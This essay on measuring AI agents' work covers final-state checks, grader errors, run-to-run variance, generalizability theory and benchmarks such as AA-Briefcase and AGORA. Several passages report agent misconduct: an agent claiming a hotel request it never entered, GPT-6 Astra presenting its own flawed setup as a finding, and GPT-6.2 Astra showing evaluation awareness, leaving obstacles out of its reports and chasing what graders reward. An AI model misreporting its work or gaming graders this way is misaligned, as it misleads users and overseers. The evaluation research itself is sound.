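Inspecting the final state matters most when the agent has to act as well as write. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation would think the agent had succeeded.

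ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such failures. Every run starts from the same records, and a language model plays a customer who supplies details when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the records with the expected ones and fails the agent for any missing, wrong or extra change. A model judges only the requirements that the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent warned the guest that the quiet room was subject to availability.

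In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 79,853 failed runs to see how many would have looked like successes. The runs came from 12 models on tasks in retail, travel, insurance and office support. In 81% of them, the agent called a tool that changes records at least once and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. These were deliberately weak signs of success, and a careful reader of the full log would have caught some of the failures. But 43% of the failed runs left an unintended extra change, which is easy to miss in a conversation about something else.

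The supplier task could include a similar check. The agent might have to enter its decision in a renewals spreadsheet as well as write the memo, and a program could compare the entry with the gold answer. An agent that guessed would be right about half the time, so the memo would still need grading.

Reading an agent's steps is more useful for diagnosing failures than for grading. Microsoft gives an example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order. An agent that opened the support ticket first or skipped an unnecessary lookup would fail, even if the booking ended up correct. Diagnoses also depend on the grader's rules. Li and colleagues attributed 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures to tool problems, but their procedure checked for unresolved tool errors first and gave each failure only one label, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update counted as a tool problem.

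### When the grader is wrong

Models now do much of the grading, and they make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, check whether ThinkingBox's simulated customers had made unsupported claims. When the models disagreed, they debated the case for up to five rounds. Two people who had not seen the models' verdicts then reviewed 60 messages the models had flagged and 60 they had cleared.

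The reviewers agreed with each other on 95% of the messages. Both accepted all 60 that the models had cleared, but they confirmed only 32 and 30 of the 60 that the models had flagged, so about half of the flags in the sample were false alarms. The debates didn't clearly help. The models' joint labels matched the reviewers' final verdicts on 78% of the sample, compared with 77% and 80% for the two models working alone.

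False alarms are especially harmful under a rule that voids a whole deliverable. LAB-AA counts only flags that its review process upholds. A builder who adopts such a rule should have a person confirm at least a sample of the flags.

All-pass grading magnifies a grader's small errors. Suppose a model grader wrongly fails 2% of the checks that a memo should pass. A perfect memo would then pass all six supplier checks 89% of the time, but all 57 checks on the merger task only 32% of the time (0.98⁵⁷ = 0.316).

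Using several judges helps only if the builder combines their verdicts correctly. LAB-AA uses three models and scores each task by the share of them that pass the work on every check. If each judge made errors at the 2% rate, a perfect memo would still average 32%. Taking a majority vote on each check first would raise this to about 93%, if the judges erred independently. Using judges from different companies may make their errors more independent and may also reduce the risk of a model favoring its own work. Artificial Analysis reports little such favoritism among its three judges.

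The builder can test a grader before using it. The supplier task has four possible figures, so a colleague can write a memo for each, plus a correct memo in clumsy prose and a wrong one in excellent prose. If the grader scores the well-written wrong memo above the clumsy correct one, the rubric or the grader needs to be revised.

### The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam result shows what can go wrong when people do the grading. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, which consists of essays and two performance tests.

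Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reran the multiple-choice questions and got 75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% originally. But he disputed the 90th percentile ranking. It matched a chart from a February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the July chart, the same score was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and slightly below the middle of those who passed. On the written half alone, he estimated that it was at the 42nd percentile among first-time takers and the 15th among those who passed.

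Martínez also criticized how Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam, graded the written answers. Official graders follow detailed guidance for each question, train for the job, and practice by blindly grading 30 answers until their scores agree. Katz and colleagues reported no formal rubric and no training in bar exam grading. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland's examiners, who don't say what scores those answers received. Their grading wasn't blind at first. They later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose scores matched or exceeded theirs, but Martínez replied that those lawyers presumably had no rubric or training either.

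Errors in the written scores affect GPT-4's ranking much more than the conclusion that it passed. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the passing mark in most places, so the written scores would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion, as Martínez accepts. But taking nine points off its score on the written half would move it from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half.

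Law professors at the University of Maryland have since used a more natural comparison, grading models' answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, OpenAI's o3 received grades from A+ to B in spring 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 received two A+s, a B+ and five grades in the A range. The professors suggested that progress might be leveling off, but said this could be noise in a small sample.

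Their results are weak evidence of a plateau. An A+ is the highest grade, so the scale can't measure improvement beyond it. The professors also attribute one of o3's two lowest grades to human error and the other to the Supreme Court overruling *Chevron*, a major precedent in administrative law, after the model's training data ended. With so few exams, two grades like these can change the whole comparison. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the two at the top of LAB-AA.

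### Why a few long tasks give unstable scores

Ten document packets are a small sample too. An agent's score on them depends partly on which packets the builder happened to write and partly on chance variation between runs.

An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They tested three models in two harnesses, each with two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, and ran every combination ten times on each repair, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

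Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run went on to search a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, looked more carefully at the code and solved the task.

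On a 500-task benchmark, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points would take about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point would take 36. If luck on each task is independent of luck on the others, the same variation per task would give a ten-task test a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(500/10), or about 11 points.

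Education researchers faced the problem of choosing tasks decades earlier. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, studied practical tests in which, for example, fifth and sixth graders found which paper towel absorbs the most water, identified the contents of sealed boxes by connecting circuits to them, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry surroundings. Trained raters scored this complex work consistently, although many people had worried that they would disagree. The main source of error was the choice of tasks, because students who did well on one investigation could do badly on another. A reliable score therefore required many tasks. The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics and in practical job tests for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

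A later correction complicates this result. As *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* explains, students usually do each task only once. If a student does badly on the circuits task, we can't tell from the data whether circuits are a weakness or the student was having a bad day. Agent tests have the same problem when each agent does each task once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise points out that a single run per task isn't enough to calculate the noise in benchmarks with model judges. With agents, the solution is simply to repeat each task.

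### How many tasks and how many runs

*Generalizability theory*, the statistical method that Shavelson and colleagues used, separates these sources of variation and predicts how much more testing would help. For agents that all take the same tasks, the generalizability coefficient is

V_a / (V_a + V_at/n + V_r/(nk)),

where:

- V_a is the variance between agents, or how much they truly differ on average
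- V_at is the agent-by-task variance, or how much each agent does unusually well or badly on particular tasks
- V_r is the run variance, or how much an agent's score changes when it repeats a task
- n is the number of tasks
- k is the number of runs of each task

A value of 1 would mean that all the variance in the scores reflects real differences between agents, and 0.5 would mean that half of it is noise.

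Suppose the variances are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. For ten tasks run once, the coefficient is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.010 + 0.008), or 0.53. The last column below gives the chance that an agent whose true score is 10 points lower will get the higher measured score, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Coefficient | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
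| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.53 | 30% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 10 | Unlimited | – | 0.67 | 24% |
| 91 | 1 | 91 | 0.91 | 6% |

Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error. Running the same ten tasks ten times helps only a little, because repetition reduces only the last term of the formula. If an agent happens to be good at reading gate logs and three of the ten packets contain one, it will keep that advantage in every run.

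More tasks are therefore the better use of a fixed number of runs. But a good packet may take days to write, while another run may cost a few dollars. With the same variances, these are the numbers of tasks needed to reach two common targets:

| Runs of each task | Tasks for a coefficient of 0.8 | Tasks for a coefficient of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 81 |
| 3 | 26 | 57 |
| 10 | 22 | 49 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 45 |

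With three runs of each task, the builder would have to write 10 fewer packets in the first case and 24 fewer in the second. Going from three runs to ten reduces the number by much less.

The tasks also have to differ from each other. Ten versions of the supplier packet with new names and dates would favor the same agents every time, so they would count as little more than one task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found something similar with whole benchmarks. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, drawing a fixed number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

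The coefficient depends on which agents the builder compares. If they range from very weak to very strong, V_a is large and even a modest test ranks them well. Among a few similar agents, V_a might be only 0.002, and the coefficient for 91 tasks run once would drop from 0.91 to 0.50. The coefficient also applies only to rankings. A claim that an agent succeeds on 70% of such tasks has an additional source of error, because a hard set of packets lowers every agent's score without changing their order.

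Adding more tasks doesn't reduce some errors. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness on nine benchmarks, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the model coefficients by less than 0.10, because the benchmarks used only two or three harnesses each. More tasks don't correct a grader's bias either, because a judge that likes one agent's writing style will favor that agent on every packet. The type of grader can also affect reliability. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the coefficient for two essays with two raters was 0.81 when the raters were people and 0.71 when they were AI models.

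A builder can estimate the variances from a pilot in which several agents each do the same varied set of packets at least twice. Differences between repeated runs give V_r. The variation in each agent's results across packets gives V_at, after adjusting for that noise and for the difficulty of each packet. The estimate of V_a will be the least certain, because a pilot may include dozens of packets but only five or six agents.

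Repeated runs are essential if the builder wants to know whether an agent is consistent. Li and colleagues ran each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
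| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus had almost twice as many tasks that it passed on every run. GPT-5.4 passed more tasks at least once, so it would be the better choice if somebody could check each result and try again after a failure. For unsupervised work, Opus would be safer, provided the company first found out which tasks it can do and used it only for those. Part of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes from run to run, as a real customer's would.

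## What agents score and what the scores leave out

The supplier task has ten files and ends in one memo. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, is the same kind of test on a scale closer to that of an office, with nearly 2,000 files and 91 tasks. At launch, the best model passed every check on 3% of the tasks.

### AA-Briefcase

According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the tasks belong to four projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week, and an agent might have to produce a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. The files, which sometimes contradict each other, include more than 3,500 emails, 25,000 Slack messages, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey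 spent months developing the tasks. To keep answers from leaking, Artificial Analysis has published only a fifth project, as an example that doesn't count toward the scores.

An agent can take up to 500 turns on a task and can submit its work or give up at any point. The 3% figure is for Claude Fable 5 and amounts to about three tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

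Weaker models mostly missed relevant files, handed in something unusable or handed in nothing. Stronger models more often missed a requirement that was stated in the assignment or only in the source files. Models at every level commonly made formatting errors and produced wrong or unfinished analysis.

The shares add up to 100% within each group of models, so these comparisons show the mix of failures at each level. Suppose a weak model fails 80 checks, 20 of them from missed requirements, and a strong model fails 40, 16 of them from missed requirements. Missed requirements then make up 25% of the weak model's failures and 40% of the strong model's, even though the strong model missed fewer.

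Agents finish these tasks quickly by human standards. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average time per task at about 23 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8, 16 for GLM-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. These figures are calculated by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, then adding the time its tools run. Fable 5, for example, wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, which takes 25.5 minutes, and its tools ran for another 3.1. A model's time therefore depends heavily on the speed of its provider's servers. Six days earlier, the launch report had put GLM-5.2 at about 20 minutes, so differences of a few minutes don't mean much.

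AA-Briefcase's 500-turn limit probably puts little pressure on agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the highest averages, at about 88 turns per task, and still scored well below the leaders. A few runs may have come close to the limit, but most runs test whether an agent can do the work and hardly test what it would skip under a deadline.

### Rank and mastery

The leaderboard has changed completely since June. These were the best entries from each company in the top 15 in early December 2026, along with Anthropic's second and third:

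| Rank | Model (reasoning setting) | Elo | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1811 | 1802–1821 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1796 | 1786–1807 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1781 | 1770–1792 |
| 7 | Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 1729 | 1719–1739 |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Neon (Xhigh) | 1697 | 1686–1708 |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | 1685 | 1675–1697 |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 1662–1682 |

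No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although OpenAI's models lead the legal benchmark LAB-AA. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a rating of 1562, 100 points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

An Elo rating describes only how an agent compares with other agents. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Sonnet 5.5, which is 30 points above Fable 5.2, would win about 54% of comparisons between them. That figure is only a rough estimate, because Artificial Analysis combines the two pairwise ratings with the rubric pass rate. Even an exact rating wouldn't show how good the work is. An agent with a 191-point lead wins three comparisons out of four, whether its memos are nearly perfect and its rival's are good, or its memos are poor and its rival's are worse. A rating of 1811 therefore doesn't show how often Sonnet 5.5 gets a whole task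 right, so the ratings can't be used to update the 3% from June.

The Remote Labor Index shows how a grader can rank agents correctly but get their scores badly wrong. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index's main measure is the share of projects on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

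The researchers also tried AI judges, which ranked the models in the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. To judge an architect's model properly, someone has to open it in the right software and look at the geometry. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a flawed 3D model, and a judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws.

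Repeated success on the same task is closer to mastery. AA-AnalystAgent, another test from Artificial Analysis, asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That percentage doesn't depend on how other models perform.

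### Missing a file or failing to combine files

Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files an agent must read to pass each check in AA-Briefcase. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that required reading only the assignment and about 40% of those that required five or more files, and the pass rate fell further for weaker models.

It is tempting to conclude that models have trouble putting information together. But an agent that needs five files also has five chances to miss one. Suppose an agent passes 55% of checks whenever it has everything it needs, and finds each necessary file with probability f. With five files, it passes 40% of checks if

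0.55 × f⁵ = 0.40,

which gives f = 0.94. Missing 6% of the files would explain the whole drop, even if the agent combined files perfectly. The checks may also differ in other ways. One that draws on five files probably involves a longer calculation than one that asks whether a presentation covers the topics in the assignment.

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 362 questions about 9,664 real documents in eight fields, including law, finance and health. Each question has a single numeric answer, which an agent has to calculate from several documents within 200 turns and an hour. The documents total 372 million tokens, far too many to read through. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 54.7%.

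An agent normally gets only the documents from the question's own field. On 104 of the questions, Guo and colleagues also gave agents the documents from all eight fields, first in separate folders and then unsorted:

| Documents available | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own field | 54.8% | 46.2% |
| All fields, in folders | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| All fields, unsorted | 38.5% | 37.5% |

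GPT-5.5's drop of 16 points must come from the search, because the questions, evidence and answers stayed the same. The number of documents alone didn't cause the drop, since GPT-5.5 did as well as before with folders that contained just as many. An agent can therefore lose as many points as in AA-Briefcase even when the evidence is no harder to combine.

The search may have hurt GPT-5.5 because it didn't find the evidence or because it ran out of resources while looking. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 exhausted its time, turns, working memory or computing resources on 24.6% of all questions, which is more than half of the ones it got wrong. The two DeepSeek models almost never did. GPT-5.5's score also depended on the harness. On the same 104 questions, it rose from 54.8% in the original, very simple harness to 68.3% in one called OpenHands.

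When the researchers sorted the wrong answers by cause, most involved skipping a needed document, taking the wrong value from the right document, or ignoring part of what the question asked for. An agent could make either of the last two mistakes even after opening every necessary file.

On AA-Briefcase, the pass rate drops from 55% on checks that need fewer files to 40% on checks that need five, but the scores don't show why. Artificial Analysis could find out by rerunning the five-file checks in two easier versions. One would give the agent only the five necessary files, and the other would give it a single document with the relevant passages from all five. If the pass rate rises to 55% in the first version, the agents had been missing files. If it rises only in the second, they had trouble working across files. If it doesn't rise in either, the five-file checks are probably just harder.

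### How people do on the same work

The launch report for AA-Briefcase gives no human scores, so it's hard to know how bad 3% is. A good analyst might also miss at least one check on most tasks, because the rubrics are long.

Graduate researchers answered 40 of AGORA's questions using a text editor and its search function. They got 82.5% right, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions. The researchers then worked through the reference solutions and confirmed all 40 official answers, so their mistakes weren't due to errors in the answer key.

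However, Guo and colleagues chose the questions in a way that makes the models look worse. They threw out any question that GPT-5.5 and both DeepSeek models all answered correctly, but didn't throw out questions that people found easy. The gap between people and models would probably be smaller without this filter. The filter also favors Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 had answered every discarded question correctly, while Gemini answered 92% of a sample of them.

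The research group Epoch AI took a more direct approach and tested whether models could do its own employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The rubrics used the standards Epoch would apply to a human employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

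All of those pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The missing 35% also tended to be the hard part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rubric that checked only for a completed experiment, a table of results and a list of findings would have missed this mistake.

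Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. People graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about using them as graders.

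One explanation for the 17 points is that most benchmarks leave out what Epoch was grading. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests end up with clear-cut tasks, because those are the ones a program can mark. Two models could be equally good at such tasks and differ a lot in judgment. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work.

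But the gap could also be partly luck. If the November study also had about 11 tasks and its scores varied as much as those in the previous section's invented example, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of about 18 points. Rubric percentages usually vary less than that, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but it is still too large to treat 17 points as a precise measure of how much better Fable 5.2 is.

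The way Epoch chooses tasks also limits how well models can score. In October, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks is sensible if the aim is to see what remains to be automated, but it means the test will keep finding that models can't do its tasks, even as the models improve.

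People wouldn't score 100% on every such test either. Suppose two equally skilled freelancers each did all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. Judges would rate the first one's work at least as good as the second one's on half of the projects, or somewhat more with ties. An agent that scores 16.1% is therefore far behind professionals, but it would match them at a score well below 100%.

### From a score to a claim about work

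A manager who sees an agent's score wants to know whether the agent could do the manager's work. Aloisi and Callaghan (2018), in *Threats to the validity of the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+)*, studied the same kind of leap for students. The University of Reading was trying out the CLA+ as a measure of how much its students improved, and the test's makers also promoted it to employers as evidence of readiness for work. The two researchers divided the reasoning from a score to a decision into steps and looked for weaknesses in each. Three of the steps apply directly to agents:

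- **Scoring:** better marks reflect better performance on the test.
- **Generalisation:** the test taker would do about as well on another version of the test.
- **Extrapolation:** the score predicts performance outside the test.

Aloisi and Callaghan's main complaint about the scoring was that good writing could make up for weak reasoning. The performance task has 18 marks, and 12 of them are for writing. They imagined a biased student who writes well and gets 15. If that student guessed every multiple-choice answer, there would be a 27% chance of a total very close to the "Proficient" level. A student who got 17 and guessed in the same way would have a 71% chance of reaching that level. Its official description includes identifying logical fallacies and interpreting numbers accurately, and neither student would have shown they could do these things.

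AA-Briefcase has a milder form of this problem. Its headline rating combines correctness with the quality of the analysis and the presentation, so a polished deck can partly make up for a wrong number. At launch, the two models with the best presentation ratings, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, looked at images of their own work about 21 and 12 times per task, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking the appearance is useful, but it doesn't make the figures right. Artificial Analysis grades the three parts separately, and a manager who mainly needs correct figures should look at the rubric pass rate.

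On generalisation, Aloisi and Callaghan found no evidence that different versions of the CLA+ are equivalent. The makers had never given the same students the same test twice. For the original CLA, researchers had estimated how much each of 87 colleges improved its students. The estimates for consecutive years correlated at only 0.55, or 0.32 without outliers, so a college could be above expectations one year and below them the next.

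Agents can easily repeat a test, but the choice of material still matters. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four projects, and tasks in the same project share files and background. If an agent happens to suit a project, it will probably do well on many of its tasks. Statisticians estimate how much independent evidence such a sample contains with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of tasks per project, and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on tasks in the same project. With 91 tasks, about 23 per project and a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is 29. So for predicting how agents would do on a fifth project, the 91 tasks might be worth only about 29 unrelated ones. The intervals on the leaderboard are about 10 points each way, which probably reflects uncertainty about these projects rather than about office work in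 general.

AGORA shows how much the field can matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the business questions and 41% of the finance questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 38% and 54%. A company that tested the two models in only one of these fields could choose the wrong one for the other. The scores may also depend on the harness. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 answered 10 of 13 business questions, compared with 5 of the same 13 in the simpler harness. With so few questions, some of that difference may be chance, but the simpler harness was probably part of the reason for GPT-5.5's low business score.

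Extrapolation is the hardest step to check. One survey of 925 graduates found that those in the bottom fifth on the CLA were three times as likely to be unemployed as those in the top fifth. But CLA scores were also related to students' SAT scores, their ethnicity and the kind of secondary school they had attended. Students who had been at a disadvantage throughout their education may have been more likely both to score badly and to end up unemployed, for reasons unrelated to critical thinking. A later survey of over 1,500 graduates also found a link between scores and employment, but didn't control for grades or SAT scores. Aloisi and Callaghan concluded that the CLA+ might be a good measure of general academic ability but not of critical thinking across different settings. They added that a full study might show the problems to be less serious than they look.

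It is easy to repeat Oller's mistake with agents. Stronger models will tend to do better both on AA-Briefcase and in offices, even if AA-Briefcase measures nothing specific to office work. A more convincing test would be whether, among agents with similar scores on general benchmarks, those with higher AA-Briefcase scores also produce work that needs less correction. Epoch's study doesn't include this comparison, but it requires less extrapolation because its tasks come from the work Epoch wants to predict.

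### What the tests leave out

Office projects depend on memory, and AA-Briefcase mostly removes the need for it. The tasks in a project build on each other from week to week, but the agent does each one in a separate run, without its own earlier work. An error in the first week's financial model therefore can't spoil the fourth week's board presentation, but the agent also can't benefit from having learned where things are or which department's figures are always late. Continuous memory could raise or lower scores, and might change the ranking. A builder could test this by running the same project both ways and comparing the results from the later weeks.

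The agent can read the thousands of emails and messages in AA-Briefcase, but it can't join the conversations. An employee who found two versions of a budget would ask the finance department which one was current, while the agent has to work it out from the files. This makes the task harder in one way, but it also means the test doesn't measure whether the agent knows when to ask, whom to ask and when to stop bothering people, which matters at work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says models are "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he points out that this standard excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A test builder can cover a small part of dealing with other people by adding a simulated colleague who answers questions slowly and sometimes wrongly.

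Every task in these benchmarks also starts with an assignment, so someone has already decided, for example, that the company needs a market overview rather than a phone call to its largest customer. An agent in AA-Briefcase has to find some hidden requirements in the source files, but it doesn't choose the assignment. Epoch's research-planning tasks come closer to testing that kind of decision. Models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

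Scores are also a poor measure of how much mistakes cost. Suppose one agent writes a perfect supplier memo 80% of the time but gets the renewal decision wrong in 5% of memos. Another is perfect only 60% of the time but gets the decision wrong in 1%, and its other faults are small omissions. If a wrong decision costs the company $200,000, the first agent's wrong decisions cost an average of $10,000 per memo and the second's cost $2,000, yet the first agent has the higher all-pass rate. Some tests do treat certain errors as worse than others. Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, for instance, credits only objectives that an agent completes without breaking a guardrail. But errors in a test have no real consequences, so the builder has to decide which ones would be costly or impossible to undo in practice, and report them separately.

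Finally, agents may behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The report also states that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Neither finding shows that scores on document tasks are too high. However, an agent that recognizes a test might check its figures more carefully than it would at work, or look for a planted trap. It might also write what it expects the grader to reward. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi gives his impression that the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted.

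A builder can look for this effect by running the same packet in two versions, one with the tidy file names and formal instructions of a benchmark, and one with a hurried request from a manager and a cluttered working folder. If the agent rejects the dashboard in the tidy version but trusts it in the cluttered one, the tidy version's score overstates how well the agent would do at work. Equal scores are less informative, because an agent that suspects a test may suspect it in both versions. The best check is for the company to have someone redo a random sample of the memos the agent wrote for real work and count how many were wrong.
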